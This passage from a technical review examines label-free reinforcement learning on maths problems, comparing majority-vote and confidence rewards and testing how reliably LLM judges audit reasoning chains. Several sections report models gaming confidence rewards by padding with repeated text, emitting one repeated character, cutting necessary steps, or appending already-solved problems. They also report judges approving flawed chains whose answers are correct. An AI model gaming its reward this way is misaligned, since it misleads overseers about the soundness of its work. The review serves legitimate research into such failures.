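Training repeatedly on the same questions makes this worse. If training makes 60 passes over 30 questions, and each wrong vote pushes in the same direction on every pass, the accumulated error is 60 × √30, or about 329. For 1,800 unrelated questions, it would be √1800, or about 42. The 26-step run used 6,656 questions from a pool of 29,000, so it hardly tested the effect of repetition.

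Within-batch misdirection does not seem to explain the whole gap, because doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one trained model with two runs per reward. On the hardest MATH-500 problems at step 10, the answer-key runs led the vote runs by 4.9 points on majority answers, while runs with the same reward differed by at most 1 point. According to the paper, Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes a Qwen model a poor test of whether a model learns the same thing from votes as from an answer key.

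### What happens in longer runs

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, vote training matched or beat answer-key training on three competition benchmarks. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with an answer key both fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size per update, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes delayed the decline but almost never prevented it. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

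The early part of these runs fits the gradient measurements, which extend only to step 20 of a 26-step run and so don't cover the later part. A model that collapses at step 1,000 could, for its first 20 steps, have had nearly the same updates as a model trained on an answer key.

The single-problem test by He and colleagues seems to conflict with the gradient results, because training only sharpened the model's initial answer on 22 of 25 problems. But the test used a batch of one question for 100 passes, so each update came entirely from that question's own gradient. It also rewarded confidence instead of votes, with confidence measured as the average log-probability of the response's tokens. On the other three problems, the outcome tracked whether the highest-rewarded response was correct. That response was usually correct on the two problems where the model went from wrong to right. On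 the third, it alternated between right and wrong, and the model lost its correct answer.

When the same researchers trained on votes for 600 steps, datasets of 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, but datasets of 512 or more did. Based on repeated errors alone, small datasets should have been the most dangerous. The researchers suggest that with a small dataset, the model overfits to a few problems without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Another possible reason is that with 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed on nearly every answer, which left GRPO almost nothing to update.

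A model can avoid a collapse even when the votes it trains on are wrong. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because almost every majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the voted answers were wrong on all 32, but the model's accuracy on two other benchmarks had improved, so the damage was limited to the problems it trained on.

### The window in which a correct answer can survive

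Early in training, while the voted answers are still changing, correct answers can still win the majority. Lin and colleagues call this period the correct-answer extinction window and identify it mainly by the flip rate, the share of problems whose voted answer changes from one step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had fallen. A low flip rate therefore means that the votes are stable, but they may have settled on a wrong answer.

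Errors should cancel poorly in their training setup. They used batches of 8 questions, updated the model on one question at a time and made 30 to 60 passes over each benchmark. For the same Llama model, a question's own gradient accounts for almost 30% of the change in its output even when all 8 questions share an update. A wrong vote can therefore influence the model's answer to that question, and it does so again on every pass.

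The reported extent of the damage is doubtful. Across three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues count 21.6% of problems as "degraded" and only 0.7% as "learned", but they define "learned" more strictly. A problem counts as degraded if at least half its responses were correct at first and accuracy then falls by more than 20 points. To count as learned, its accuracy must rise from below 15% to at least 50%, so a problem that improves from 40% to 100% counts as stable.

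The Llama figures for MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile. The 53.8% of problems classed as degraded lost 63 points of accuracy on average, which should lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, yet the reported overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The tracked votes are good evidence that correct answers can lose out permanently, but the problem counts are a poor measure of how often this happens.

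Lin and colleagues also tested whether intervening during the window helps. Their method reduces rewards while voted answers are unstable and gives a small reward to common minority answers. It also skips many updates on problems where one answer has won out over competing answers. Without an answer key, the Llama model reached 57.3% accuracy on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 52.1% with ordinary vote training.

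### Weak base models

A vote can only pick out correct answers that the model already produces. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with both rewards. Their accuracy on MATH-500 was:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer key | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% |
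| 3 billion | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% |

The smallest model learned when trained on the answer key but collapsed when trained on votes. Early in training, its rollouts for a question often included no correct answer, so the vote could only reward a wrong one. Harder training problems made this worse. The researchers got the model to 32.8% without a key by starting with easy problems, adding generated practice problems and ignoring questions on which no two rollouts agreed.

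A low starting score does not always mean a weak model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.8% on MATH-500, far below the smallest model, but was twice as accurate as that model on the easier GSM8K problems. It may have been able to solve many of the MATH-500 problems but failed to present the answers in the required form.

How long a model can train on votes before collapsing depends on more than its size. He and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. Among the seven models they compared, those that lasted longest when trained on votes also tended to gain most from training on an answer key.

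The effect of training on votes also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues, who separated sampling errors in votes from errors in the model's most probable answer, trained models on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Vote training cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9% and that of the 3-billion-parameter version from 53.6% to 46.0%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 72.4% to 76.1%. They measured accuracy at the end of training, so these figures include any decline that followed an early improvement.

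### How much carries over to reasoning steps

A rollout's gradient covers every token in its chain as well as its final answer, so two rewards that produce nearly the same update strengthen and weaken nearly the same kinds of steps. Audits of chains early in answer-key training should therefore be a reasonable guide to vote training when the model is capable and the batches are large and varied. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* estimates for three models that the gradient direction shared across questions outweighs the differences between questions once a batch exceeds 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. The audits become an unreliable guide when training repeats the same questions many times, and they are no use once a model has collapsed, as Rahman and colleagues observed when every rollout converged on one output.

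Similar updates are not evidence that either reward improves the reasoning steps, since both rewards depend on the steps only through the final answer. Part of the similarity may come from how both rewards treat responses without an extractable answer. In the first training step of the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the program could not extract an answer from a third of the responses. Both rewards give such responses zero, which trains the model to finish and to put its answer in the right place. This can raise accuracy considerably without making any reasoning step sounder.

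The remaining difference could matter for soundness. An angle of 14 degrees leaves a sideways component about a quarter as long as the answer-key update, and a cosine over all parameters cannot show which steps that component affects. Isolated arithmetic slips are likely to differ from question to question and largely cancel, but an invalid method that the model uses repeatedly would not. If vote-trained chains are less sound than key-trained ones early in training, the difference should therefore appear first in repeated errors of method, which an audit that counts only the total number of wrong steps could easily miss.

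## What do confidence rewards favour in the text of a chain?

Unlike a vote, most confidence rewards can give different scores to two rollouts with the same final answer. If a model reaches 16/64 = 1/4 once by dividing and once by cancelling the 6s, a confidence reward could favour either chain, depending on which is more predictable to the model.

### The formulas

Let T be the number of tokens in a response and N the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. At position t, the model gives each possible token v a probability p_t(v), and y_t is the token it actually writes. The main confidence rewards are:

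- Self-certainty: −(1/(T·N)) Σ_t Σ_v log(N·p_t(v)). This is the average distance (KL divergence) of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution. It is zero when every token is equally likely and has no upper limit. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made it the reward in Intuitor.
- Negative token entropy: (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v). It rises towards zero as the model becomes certain of every token. The methods RENT and EM-RL use it.
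- Average log-probability: (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t). This is another EM-RL reward, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy.
- Sequence probability: p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T). Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use it in a method called RLSC.
- Answer margin: the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token, averaged over the tokens of the final answer only. This is the reward in RLSF.

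Li and colleagues arrived at sequence probability by looking for the principle behind majority voting. They proposed maximising the probability that two sampled responses are identical, which is the sum of p(y)² over all possible responses y. This is much stricter than a vote, because two rollouts that reach 1/4 by the same sound method count as different if their wording differs.

The answer margin is closer to a vote, because the chain affects it only by changing how certain the model is of its answer. If the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the chain, any chain could produce a high margin.

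### A fluent false step and a hesitant true one

Suppose a model is simplifying 12/24. In one rollout it strikes out the 2s and writes 1/4, and in another it divides by 12 and writes 1/2. For illustration, assume that each step is four tokens long and that the vocabulary has only four tokens. At a confident position, the model's probabilities are 91%, 3%, 3% and 3%. At a less confident position, they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The model always writes the most likely token. It is confident at all four positions in the false step but at only two in the true one.

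| Reward | False step, fluent | True step, hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Negative token entropy | −0.40 | −0.84 |
| Average log-probability | −0.09 | −0.51 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The false step gets the higher reward under all four formulas. The answer margin would be 0.88 for both rollouts if the model were confident when writing each answer.

With only these two rollouts in the group, GRPO would give the false one an advantage of +1 and the true one −1. It would do the same if the gap in confidence were a hundredth as large, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all rollouts agree on the answer, a majority-vote reward gives them equal scores and so zero advantage, but a confidence reward keeps updating the model because it still ranks them by how predictable their wording is.

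### The case for rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards make sense if a model is usually less confident when it is wrong, and there is evidence that it is. Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH-500 problems had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, especially in models trained with Intuitor. But they pooled responses from easy and hard problems, so the link between confidence and correctness that GRPO can use is probably weaker, as it was in Xie and colleagues' sample. The test also provides no evidence about individual steps.

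Rewarding confidence can produce large gains early in training, even though its updates match those of an answer key less closely than vote updates do. After 10 training steps with self-certainty, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics rose from 54.4% to 61.8%, compared with 59.6% for training on an answer key. Training on mathematics with self-certainty also raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while answer-key training left it at 8.5%.

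Confidence rewards may be most useful in the first stage of training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for one pass over the data with self-certainty and a second with an answer key. It scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the key. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that lowering a model's entropy before reinforcement learning helped, but doing so afterwards steadily reduced accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

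Researchers disagree about which models benefit. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EM-RL was based on the idea that instruction-tuned models have reasoning abilities that lower entropy can bring out. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that self-certainty training only harmed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose MATH-500 accuracy fell from 63.6% to 49.6% in 80 steps. When they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, only the blends with high initial entropy improved much. The blends presumably also differed in how well they followed instructions, so entropy may not be the cause. Instruction-tuned models can also improve, as Zhao and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% with self-certainty.

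### Shorter, longer and repetitive chains

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with five rewards, tuning the settings for each. Accuracy declined slowly under self-certainty and majority voting. Responses became shorter and shorter under sequence probability. The model padded its responses with repeated text under token entropy and average log-probability.

Sequence probability favours short responses because each additional token multiplies the reward by a number below one. A 20-token chain with 95% probability per token scores 0.36. A 200-token chain with 99% probability per token scores 0.13, although each of its tokens is more probable. Leaving out a necessary step therefore raises the reward if the remaining text stays about as predictable.

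Rewards that average over tokens have the opposite weakness. If a model writes a 100-token chain with an average entropy of 0.4, then repeats itself for 300 tokens with an average entropy of 0.02, the average for the whole response drops to about 0.12, and the reward improves even though the reasoning hasn't changed.

Zhao and colleagues observed both failures in other models. When the reward was the logarithm of sequence probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly shrank and its accuracy collapsed. Dividing the log-probability by length made Qwen2.5-1.5B write overly long responses instead. With negative entropy as the reward, the same model soon produced a single repeated character for every question. As a likely remedy for the bias towards short responses, He and colleagues suggest average log-probability, but it was one of the two rewards that led to repetition in their own experiment.

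Li and colleagues present shorter responses as an advantage of sequence probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. They suggest the method may make intermediate reasoning more credible, but they did not measure response length or whether the steps were sound. One response they praise for its cleaner logic solves a different problem from the one printed beside it, so it is poor evidence for sounder reasoning.

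It is also unclear how much of their gain came from rewarding confidence. In a variant they found worked better, each response's weight is its probability plus a constant such as 0.1. A 500-token response with a probability of 98% per token has a total probability of about 0.00004, so the constant makes up almost all of its weight. The model therefore learns nearly equally from confident and hesitant long responses.

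Self-certainty is also an average, so padding can raise it. When Zhao and colleagues computed the reward with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answer. Responses grew sharply longer and accuracy collapsed. Computing the reward with the current version of the model prevented this in their main experiments. But Qwen2.5-7B tended to continue to an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given. Training with their original settings made this worse, so they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses.

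He et al. attribute the slower decline under self-certainty to its weaker pressure on the model compared with rewarding probability directly. The decline may also be slower because the model learned little. In their tests with different numbers of rollouts, training with self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved the model much. Majority voting avoids these distortions of length and wording because it does not score the text of the chain.

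### How accuracy rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues trained models with three confidence rewards on 7,500 competition problems. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. They also tracked how often the models used 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "check" and "alternatively", which often introduce a doubt or a new approach. The results for self-certainty on MATH-500 were:

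| Model | Measure | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| | Word frequency | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| | Word frequency | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
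| | Word frequency | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The paper attributes the pattern to a shift from too little confidence to too much. At first, the model writes doubts about correct results and may run out of space before giving an answer. Training suppresses these doubts because transitional words tend to appear where the model is uncertain. Eventually the model sticks with its first idea even when it is wrong.

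One problem in the paper asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept revisiting how to write it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps of training with token entropy, it gave a short, sound solution. After 80 steps, it reduced all the powers correctly but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x and, without checking the sum, answered −5x + 3.

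Much of the early gain came from presentation. Among the roughly 500 responses of Qwen2.5-3B to MATH-500, the number with a correct answer in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps. The number with a correct answer in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289. By step 40 it had fallen to 261. (The paper gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own table.)

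Length limits probably matter too. Training Qwen3-4B with token entropy raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 59.1% to 78.8% after 80 steps, but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.0% to 30.8%. The limit was 3,072 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. Cutting out doubts helps most when long responses would hit the limit, and may do harm when a hard problem needs the extra work.

The severity of the decline varies between experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on far more mathematics, was still improving on MATH-500 after 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same dataset with nearly the same batch size and penalty, and report that accuracy stayed near its peak for two passes over the data. Neither paper explains this conflict. By contrast, in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026),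 the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 73.43% to zero between steps 30 and 80 while its self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54.

### Why confidence can help first and harm later

Lu and colleagues constructed a simple model in which this reversal must happen. The first token of each response selects one of three branches, and only one branch is correct. The branches differ in how certain the model is about the token that follows:

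| Branch | Certainty of what follows | Share at the start | Share at the peak of accuracy | Share in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and wrong | Low | 80% | 24% | 0% |
| Correct | Medium | 19% | 52% | 0% |
| Rare and wrong | High | 1% | 24% | 100% |

Rewarding self-certainty first moves probability from the common wrong branch to the correct one. It then moves probability to the rare wrong branch, so accuracy falls to zero while average self-certainty keeps rising. The researchers chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example proves that the reversal is possible but not that it explains any particular training run.

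A vote on the same starting model would reward the common wrong branch and immediately drive out the correct one. Self-certainty can promote a correct minority answer, but also a wrong answer that the model almost never gave. The idea that training only sharpens a model's original preferences therefore fits self-certainty less well than voting. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty, so their general argument about sharpening does not directly cover self-certainty.

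Chains contain both routine text and difficult decisions, and averaging certainty over all tokens mixes the two. Lu and colleagues sorted the tokens of each response by certainty and trained models using the average certainty of one band at a time as the reward. Rewarding the most certain 10% of tokens brought quick gains and a large decline later, while rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the early gain. A likely reason is that a model can easily add routine text that already has high certainty, but can raise its lowest certainties only by changing the parts where it is uncertain.

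SIF compares responses at ten levels of certainty. One response beats another if it is more certain on at least eight levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens from the training update. These rules make padding and extreme brevity less rewarding, but a response with a false step can still win every comparison if the model writes that step with uniform confidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with SIF averaged 39.2% accuracy over 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for the best Intuitor checkpoint.

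Another safeguard is to filter out questions on which the answers vary too much or too little. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) uses this filter in EMPO, a method that groups answers by meaning and rewards those in the larger groups. Without the filter, a model could overfit to confident wrong answers without reasoning carefully.

### Words of doubt and actual checks

Transitional words are a poor measure of soundness. The short, correct solution to the polynomial problem contained almost none, while the untrained model's long chain was full of them and never gave an answer. Their frequency also does not track accuracy. It fell most in the first 20 training steps, when two of the three models in the table were improving. In Qwen3-4B, it then stayed level while accuracy dropped another five points.

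A chain can also repeat a check without catching an error. Lu and colleagues describe a response from the end of an Intuitor run in which the model had to list the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and verified the divisors but left out 142. The response's average self-certainty was 101.60, up from 93.74 at the run's most accurate checkpoint. Repeating a list makes the next repetition easier to predict, so this kind of checking can earn a higher reward than a fresh calculation that might reveal the mistake.

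Neither paper measured how many steps were wrong before and after training. A fall in correct answers means more chains go wrong somewhere, but the cause could be a few careless sums like −5x or a wider use of invalid methods. The chains that still reach the correct answer could have become more sound, less sound or merely shorter.

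## How can soundness be audited, and can the auditors be trusted?

To learn whether training made chains more or less sound, someone has to check their steps before and after training. Human experts can do this slowly, and formal programs can do it for chains that translate into logic or code. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of chains, so most audits use a second language model as the judge, and their results are only as reliable as its judgments.

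### Human experts

PRM800K is a public dataset of 800,000 human judgments of single steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) describes the PRM800K labels as +1 for a correct step that moves the solution forward, 0 for a neutral step and −1 for a wrong one.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to mark only the first wrong step in each solution, if any. Later steps are harder to label. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though it uses the wrong value. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by 12 models, and the annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a judge that calls everything correct scores zero.

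Even experts often disagreed. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined until three gave the same result. Even with reference solutions to consult, no three annotators agreed on about 30% of the solutions, which the researchers threw out. On the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Judges probably do better on this benchmark than they would on ordinary chains, because it leaves out the most disputed cases.

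The labels also show how often a correct answer hides a wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Correct-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

Xie and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found a wrong step in half of their solutions that had correct answers. The human labels make that figure plausible for hard problems.

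### Formal checking

A program can check a step with certainty once the step is in a formal language. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates a chain of reasoning into first-order logic and lists the premises that the chain needs. But a valid deduction can start from a false premise, such as "the sky is purple", which logic alone cannot reject. The method therefore has a language model judge whether each premise comes from the source text or is acceptable as common sense. Formal checking leaves the model less to judge, but the audit still depends on its judgment.

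### CoT-Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts has the correct final answer. If a model samples n rollouts for a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, which replaces c, the number of rollouts with the correct answer, with d, the number that have both the correct answer and a reasoning chain that a judge approves. If two of four rollouts are correct but the judge approves only one of them, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

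Wen and colleagues introduced the metric to settle a dispute about training with an answer key. Trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base model often catches up when given enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base models were often reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

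They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained against an answer key with a variant of GRPO. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each correct-answer chain three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@k as k increased, but the trained model had the higher CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and it had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

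The researchers also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of chains with correct answers that the judge approved rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still rated the reasoning in a substantial fraction of its responses as flawed.

Wen and colleagues checked the judge by reading its verdicts on difficult problems. In one problem, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square but still reached the correct answer, 480. The judge identified this error. Such cases show that the judge can find real errors, but not how many it misses.

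### Testing the judge with planted errors

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, measured what the judge misses. They took 720 correct-answer solutions by Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, written in the models' long "thinking" mode, to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four damaged copies of each solution:

- Intermediate numeric error: one number around the middle of the chain changes to a similar one, such as 52 to 53. The final answer stays correct.
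- Truncation: the last quarter of the chain disappears, and the correct answer follows the cut.
- Final-answer error: only the final answer changes.
- Consistent final-answer error: the same wrong number replaces the correct answer wherever it appears in the chain.

Three judges checked every version three times, using the original prompt with small additions for the other languages. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B are larger. These are the shares of solutions that each judge accepted by majority:

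| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Intermediate numeric error | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Truncation | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final-answer error | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent final-answer error | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A false number in the middle of the chain made no detectable difference to any judge. A false number at the end led to a 75-point drop for V4-Flash and a 64-point drop for Qwen3.6. Both of these larger judges were more lenient when the wrong answer ran through the whole chain than when it appeared only at the end, although the first version contains more errors. They seem to check mainly whether the chain agrees with its answer and whether the answer is correct. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

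Requiring approval in all three checks does not solve the problem, because a model that overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again. Wen and colleagues reasoned that if a judge wrongly approves a chain with probability p, three checks would all do so with probability p³, but this assumes the checks are independent. When all three checks had to approve a chain, R1-distill accepted 42% of the chains with a false middle number and only 36% of the unedited ones.

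The planted errors may be milder than they sound. Nobody checked whether later steps used the altered number, and in a chain of 20,000 tokens it could belong to an abandoned attempt. A truncated chain may also have reached its answer before the cut. The unedited solutions had correct answers but not necessarily sound chains, so the judges may have been right to reject some of them. The test is strong evidence that these judges miss isolated slips, but it did not include invalid methods, such as treating a rhombus as a square or cancelling digits.

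### What remains of the CoT-Pass@k result

If a judge approves nearly every chain that reaches a correct answer, CoT-Pass@k should be almost the same as Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues found this pattern in newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge and k = 64, the average gap between the two metrics was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge approved 62% of correct-answer chains from the older models and 95% from the newer ones.

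The gap also shrinks for a reason unrelated to soundness. With 64 rollouts per question and k = 64, a question counts as solved if the judge approves a single rollout. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer 20 times, always by an unsound chain, and the judge wrongly approves only 10% of such chains. If the judge's errors are independent, it will approve at least one of the 20 chains 88% of the time. Newer models typically give dozens of correct answers to each question they solve, so even a good judge could miss widespread unsoundness at large k.

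A small gap is therefore no evidence that a newer model's chains are sound. A high CoT-Pass@k is not evidence of soundness either, because a judge that ignored the chain would give the same score whenever the answers were correct.

The result for older models is harder to dismiss. Four judges, including R1-distill, gave average gaps between 19.7 and 21.5 points for the Qwen2.5 models, so something in those chains affected their verdicts. Wrong approvals alone also cannot explain the advantage that Wen and colleagues found, because they would raise the base model's CoT-Pass@k towards its Pass@k, and on Pass@k the base model catches up with the trained model. The judge must have rejected many of the base model's chains, and the worked cases show that some of those rejections were right.

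But the judge may have been more lenient with the trained model. Nobody has measured the judge's error rates on chains by Qwen2.5-32B or DAPO-Qwen-32B, and the planted errors were all in chains by Qwen3.5. If training made unsound chains look more orderly, the judge could approve more of them without any gain in soundness. The evidence favours a real improvement on the two AIME sets, but its size is unknown.

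### Why a correct answer misleads the judge

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested stronger judges on 1,001 solutions with valid answers and invalid reasoning. They created the flaws by removing a necessary step, shuffling the steps, deleting a fact from the question, or replacing the argument with a circular one. The instructions told the judges to mark such solutions down and included examples. The share that each model still graded as flawless varied widely:

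| Judge | Flawed solutions graded as flawless |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17% |

All nine models in the study gave full marks to at least 90% of the sound solutions and to fewer than 3% of those with wrong answers. The choice of judge matters a great deal, and training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee better results. Three PRMs and one other judging model recognised only 42% to 68% of the flawed solutions as flawed.

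Some of these flaws count only under a strict standard. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but treated the subtraction as something the writer had done "internally". A reader can easily fill that gap, and people in the same study were close to chance at spotting missing steps. The models were much better at recognising circular arguments.

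Sun and colleagues found that correct final answers made four open-weight models more likely to approve flawed solutions. When they added 1 to the final answers of flawed solutions the models had approved, leaving the reasoning unchanged, between 51% and 87% of the verdicts reversed, depending on the model. Altering only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect.

### Errors in the other direction

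A judge can also be too harsh. Mittal and Arike selected 450 chains from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. In each one, they had a language model rewrite a middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. They tested judges on the original and altered versions, either showing the chain only up to the step in question or showing all of it:

| Judge | Errors detected, one step | False alarms, one step | Errors detected, whole chain | False alarms, whole chain |
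|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

When shown the whole chain, the judges reported an error in 40% to 55% of the chains in which humans had approved every step. When a chain contained an error, the judges identified the erroneous step only 56% to 68% of the time.

These judges caught most planted errors, while those tested by Taşaltı and colleagues missed nearly all the altered numbers, but the tasks were very different. The PRM800K chains had a median of 13 steps, while the Qwen3.5 chains had medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on most benchmarks. The rewritten steps also broke the logic of the argument, and the prompt asked the judge to locate an inconsistency. A judge has no single error rate that applies to every kind of chain, flaw and prompt.

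Missing steps were hard to detect here too. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave the same chains 2.2 when it could see what was missing.

### How a weak judge hides a change

Let s be the share of sound chains, a the share of sound chains that the judge accepts, and b the share of unsound chains that it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is

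A = s·a + (1 − s)·b = b + s(a − b)

so a change in soundness shows up in the acceptance rate only after multiplication by a − b. Take a judge that accepts 95% of sound chains and 90% of unsound ones. If training raises soundness from 50% to 80%, acceptance rises only from 92.5% to 94%. A harsher judge can be far more useful:

| Judge | Accepts sound chains | Accepts unsound chains | Acceptance at 50% soundness | Acceptance at 80% soundness | Chains needed before and after |
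|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 94.0% | about 4,400 each |
| Harsh, with o4-mini's rates for whole chains | 59.6% | 5.8% | 32.7% | 48.8% | about 140 each |

The last column gives the number of independent chains needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The harsh judge wrongly rejects two-fifths of sound chains, but detecting the change with it still takes far fewer chains because its rejection rates for sound and unsound chains differ so much.

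An auditor who knows a and b can work backwards to the true soundness:

s = (A − b) / (a − b)

A one-point error in A shifts the estimate of s by 20 points with the lenient judge and by about two with the harsh one.

Auditing more chains cannot correct for changes in the judge's error rates during training. Suppose soundness stays at 50%, but the model learns to write unsound chains more fluently and the lenient judge now accepts 93% of them. Acceptance rises from 92.5% to 94%, the same increase as when soundness rose to 80%.

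### Designing a before-and-after audit

A reliable audit of soundness needs at least three models: the original, one trained without labels and one trained with an answer key. Both training runs should use the same questions in the same order for the same number of steps. The auditor should sample all three models on the same test questions, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit. Without the answer-key model, the auditor could credit label-free training with an improvement in soundness that either reward would produce, for example by teaching the model to finish its solutions within the limit. Comparing the two trained models again at equal accuracy would help show whether they differ in soundness only because one has learned more.

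The judge's exact version and prompt must stay fixed, and a model's name is not enough to identify the version. Taşaltı and colleagues queried V4-Flash through DeepSeek's own service before July 31, 2026, when that name began to refer to retrained versions. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone who claims correctness report the verifier's version, the filtering rule and the verifier's known failure modes.

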